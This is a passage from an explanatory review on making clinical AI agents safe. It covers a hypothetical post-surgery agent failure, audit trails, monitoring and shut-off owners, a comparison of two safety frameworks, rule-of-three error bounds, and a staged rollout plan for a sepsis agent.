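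To show how these problems combine, Mirto and colleagues constructed an example of an agent that supports patients after surgery. The table sets out the example, starting with the patient's first message.

| What happens | What could catch the problem |
|---|---|
| A patient reports a new symptom | No problem yet |
| The agent retrieves kidney test results that are 105 minutes old | A 60-minute age limit on results used for decisions about medicines |
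| It classifies the symptom as routine discomfort, but classifies the same message differently when the wording changes | Repeat runs with reworded messages |
| It drafts advice to change a medicine and doesn't alert staff | A rule on when to escalate |
| It marks the case as resolved without recording which results it used | A check that the log is complete |
| A follow-up task gets low priority and misses the nurses' shift change | An alarm for delayed handovers |

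In a component test, the search would return a properly formatted record, the classifier could meet its accuracy target, and the message could read well. The patient would still receive advice based on old results, and no nurse would know about the symptom. A test of the whole run could reveal both failures and would show whether the age limit on results stops the agent before it drafts the advice.

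The researchers made up the sequence and the 60-minute limit in this example, and the main observed fact behind it is that language models sometimes give patients unsafe answers. The ASCENT experiment gives stronger evidence that separate tests can mislead, because a model did far worse when it had to build on its own earlier conclusions. Whole-run tests take more work, because somebody has to build realistic patients, records and staff responses. Only 14 of the 262 papers focused mainly on whether a system remains valid over time.

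### Records, monitoring and the power to switch it off

No set of tests will find every error, so a hospital also needs ways to discover and limit the ones that get through.

| Safeguard | How it protects patients | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Staff can trace an injury to a particular step | Storage, and another copy of private data | It omits what the agent read |
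| Monitoring | Staff notice changes in errors, alerts or rejected advice | Time to investigate false alarms | Missed patients leave few signs |
| Incident reporting | Other wards and hospitals learn of a fault | Staff time | Nobody suspects the software |
| Rollback | Staff can cancel pending orders or restore an earlier version | Keeping the old version ready | It can't undo treatment already given |
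| Named owner | One person has the authority to stop the agent | Senior staff time | The owner is away or lacks real authority |

An audit trail for the man with chest pain should contain enough detail to tell a design fault from a hospital setting or a doctor's mistake:

- each result the agent read, with the time of the test and the time of the reading;
- every tool call, with its purpose, inputs and output;
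- the versions of the language model, instructions and calculator, and the threshold in force;
- the recommendation, the alternatives the agent rejected and any warnings or blocks;
- what the doctor saw, what she changed or approved, and when.

Dinc and Ardic call for records of the guidelines an agent consulted, the options it rejected and the point at which human review began. Lee and colleagues would also record the purpose of each tool call, which would reveal unnecessary access that isn't visible in the final answer. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) points to two existing record types for this, AuditEvent and Provenance, in FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, also recommend logs that reveal tampering and contain as little personal information as possible.

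A log shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its reasoning because, as Lee and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning doesn't establish why it made a choice. The data and tool calls are better evidence.

Mirto and colleagues recommend that monitoring immediately block any action that breaks a firm safety rule, without waiting to see how often it happens. Rates are still useful for spotting trends, but they are unreliable in small samples. If 2 of 25 recommendations are unsafe, the observed rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%, even if the recommendations are independent.

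There is little evidence on how well hospitals monitor, change or retire AI models. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found repeated calls for models to have owners, reporting structures and retirement plans, but few direct studies of what organisations do in practice.

### Two frameworks compared

Several groups have combined these safeguards into frameworks. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the consensus of a taskforce on voice AI, with experts from industry, universities and clinical informatics. The taskforce worked from five use cases and sorted the risks by whether they concern the agent, the data, the patient or the clinician. Dinc and Ardic offer a more general framework for clinical agents, which sets limits according to the type of patient, the actions the agent may take and the danger of a wrong decision.

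| Topic | Voice-AI taskforce | Dinc and Ardic | Support beyond expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | Answers based on a knowledge source, and a mandatory checklist for conversations | A list of permitted actions and firm stopping points | Simulations support restricted tools, but not the conversation checklist |
| Escalation | Triggers that testers have tried to defeat | Human review when confidence is low | Benchmarks show that models escalate unreliably, but not which triggers work best |
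| Clinicians | Prioritised alerts and the power to override | Approval of high-impact decisions | Experiments show that reviewers catch some errors and miss many |
| Patients | Checks that the agent suits the patient, equal access and bias tests | Monitoring for differences between groups | Benchmarks have found differences between groups, but not a proven remedy |
| Accountability | A defined liability framework | Clinicians remain responsible, with a full audit trail | None |
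| Wider use | Continuous evaluation | Gradual expansion after formal validation | None for agents |

The taskforce pays more attention than Dinc and Ardic to how patients communicate with the agent. A voice system has to verify who is speaking and transcribe the words correctly, since confusing "fifteen" with "fifty" could lead to a very different dose. Dinc and Ardic say more about the agent's authority to act, which matters more for a system that places orders. They also leave responsibility with the clinician, which the American Medical Association wants to change.

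There is no evidence that adopting either framework reduces patient injuries. The taskforce's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Dinc and Ardic's paper is a peer-reviewed viewpoint, and they note that no controlled trial has validated their approach. Other research supports some parts of the frameworks, but the conversation checklist, the division of responsibility and the gradual expansion are based only on expert opinion.

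### How many error-free cases are enough?

Before it widens an agent's powers, a hospital needs to know how much a clean test proves. Suppose an agent makes no severe errors in 300 representative cases. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because rare errors may not appear in a small sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

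(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 3/300, or about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean cases. Even that may not be reassuring at a hospital with 30,000 patients a year, where a rate of 0.1% would mean 30 severe errors a year.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The cases resemble future patients.** If only 30 of the 300 were on dialysis, the bound for dialysis patients is about 10%.
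- **The cases are independent.** Ten reworded versions of 30 cases don't count as 300. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks, for example, come from only 100 original cases.
- **Reviewers find every severe error.** If they notice only 60% of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.7%.
- **The system and its surroundings stay the same.** A new language model or a change in the laboratory can make the old result irrelevant.
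- **There were no severe errors at all.** With one error in 300 cases, the bound is about 1.6%.

The hospital also has to choose the number of test cases in advance. If it fixes each error and retests the agent on the same cases until the agent passes, the result provides little evidence of how the agent will perform on new patients.

### Introducing a sepsis agent in four stages

*From Prediction to Agency* (2026), a theoretical preprint, argues that trust in a system's diagnoses doesn't justify trust in its actions. It proposes introducing agents slowly. They would make proposals in a protected test environment from 2027 to 2029 and gain supervised autonomy only from 2033. A hospital could apply the same idea to a single agent. In this hypothetical example, the agent reads the record, runs a sepsis model and orders a lactate test for high-risk patients, while doctors decide on antibiotics.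 All the limits in the table are invented.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Stop and investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrospective test | Process 3,000 past hospital stays | It makes one severe error, or sensitivity is below 60% |
| 2. Silent trial | Process 3,000 current stays without showing its output | It makes one severe error, or produces 25% more alerts than in stage 1 |
| 3. Drafts for approval | Propose lactate tests to a doctor | One severe error reaches a patient, or doctors miss more than 20% of errors planted in practice drafts |
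| 4. Limited action | Order lactate tests on one ward | One severe error reaches a patient, or it orders tests for ten new patients in a day |

The hospital first has to define a severe error. Here, it means that the agent mishandled the information it had, for instance by using another patient's results, treating a missing value as normal or failing to pass on a high score. The sensitivity limit covers cases that the model itself misses. Good sepsis models still miss many patients, so no agent would pass if every missed case counted as a severe error.

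The retrospective test should run the whole sequence and give the agent only the data that were available at each moment. If the file already contains a result that arrived six hours later, the test will make the agent look better than it is. The rule of no severe errors is also hard to meet. An agent with a true severe-error rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases, and even an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. After a failure, the hospital should fix the fault and retest the agent on new cases.

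The silent trial then shows how the agent handles late results, unfinished notes and network faults. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe a lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap, which such trials could help fill. If 4.1% of patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, 3,000 stays include about 123 cases. A measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so the hospital might need a longer trial to trust that figure.

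A silent trial suits a risk model better than a complete agent. If an agent orders a lactate test during a silent trial, nobody draws the blood, so the hospital can't see how the agent would handle the result or how staff would respond. The hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output shows that a patient is in danger.

There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this phase has received less attention than either model development or formal clinical evaluation. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

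In the third stage, the agent's work can affect patients for the first time, but only through a doctor. The hospital can measure how many drafts doctors change and how many planted errors they catch. It needs to plant enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If doctors catch 16 out of 20, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

In the last stage, the agent orders the test itself. Suppose the ward admits 20 patients a day and the model flags 188 in every 1,000, as in the Michigan example. The agent should then order tests for about four new patients a day. A limit of ten patients a day would stop the agent if a sudden fault, such as a change in a laboratory's units of measurement, made every patient look ill. The agent would reach that limit by chance only about twice a year. When the agent stops, its alerts should go to a nurse, because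 otherwise patients with sepsis would go unnoticed.

The hospital should return to the silent trial whenever it changes the language model, and it should keep a comparison group. It could introduce the agent on different wards in a random order and compare how quickly patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. If treatment is no faster after a period chosen in advance, the hospital should switch off the agent, even if the agent has made no severe errors.
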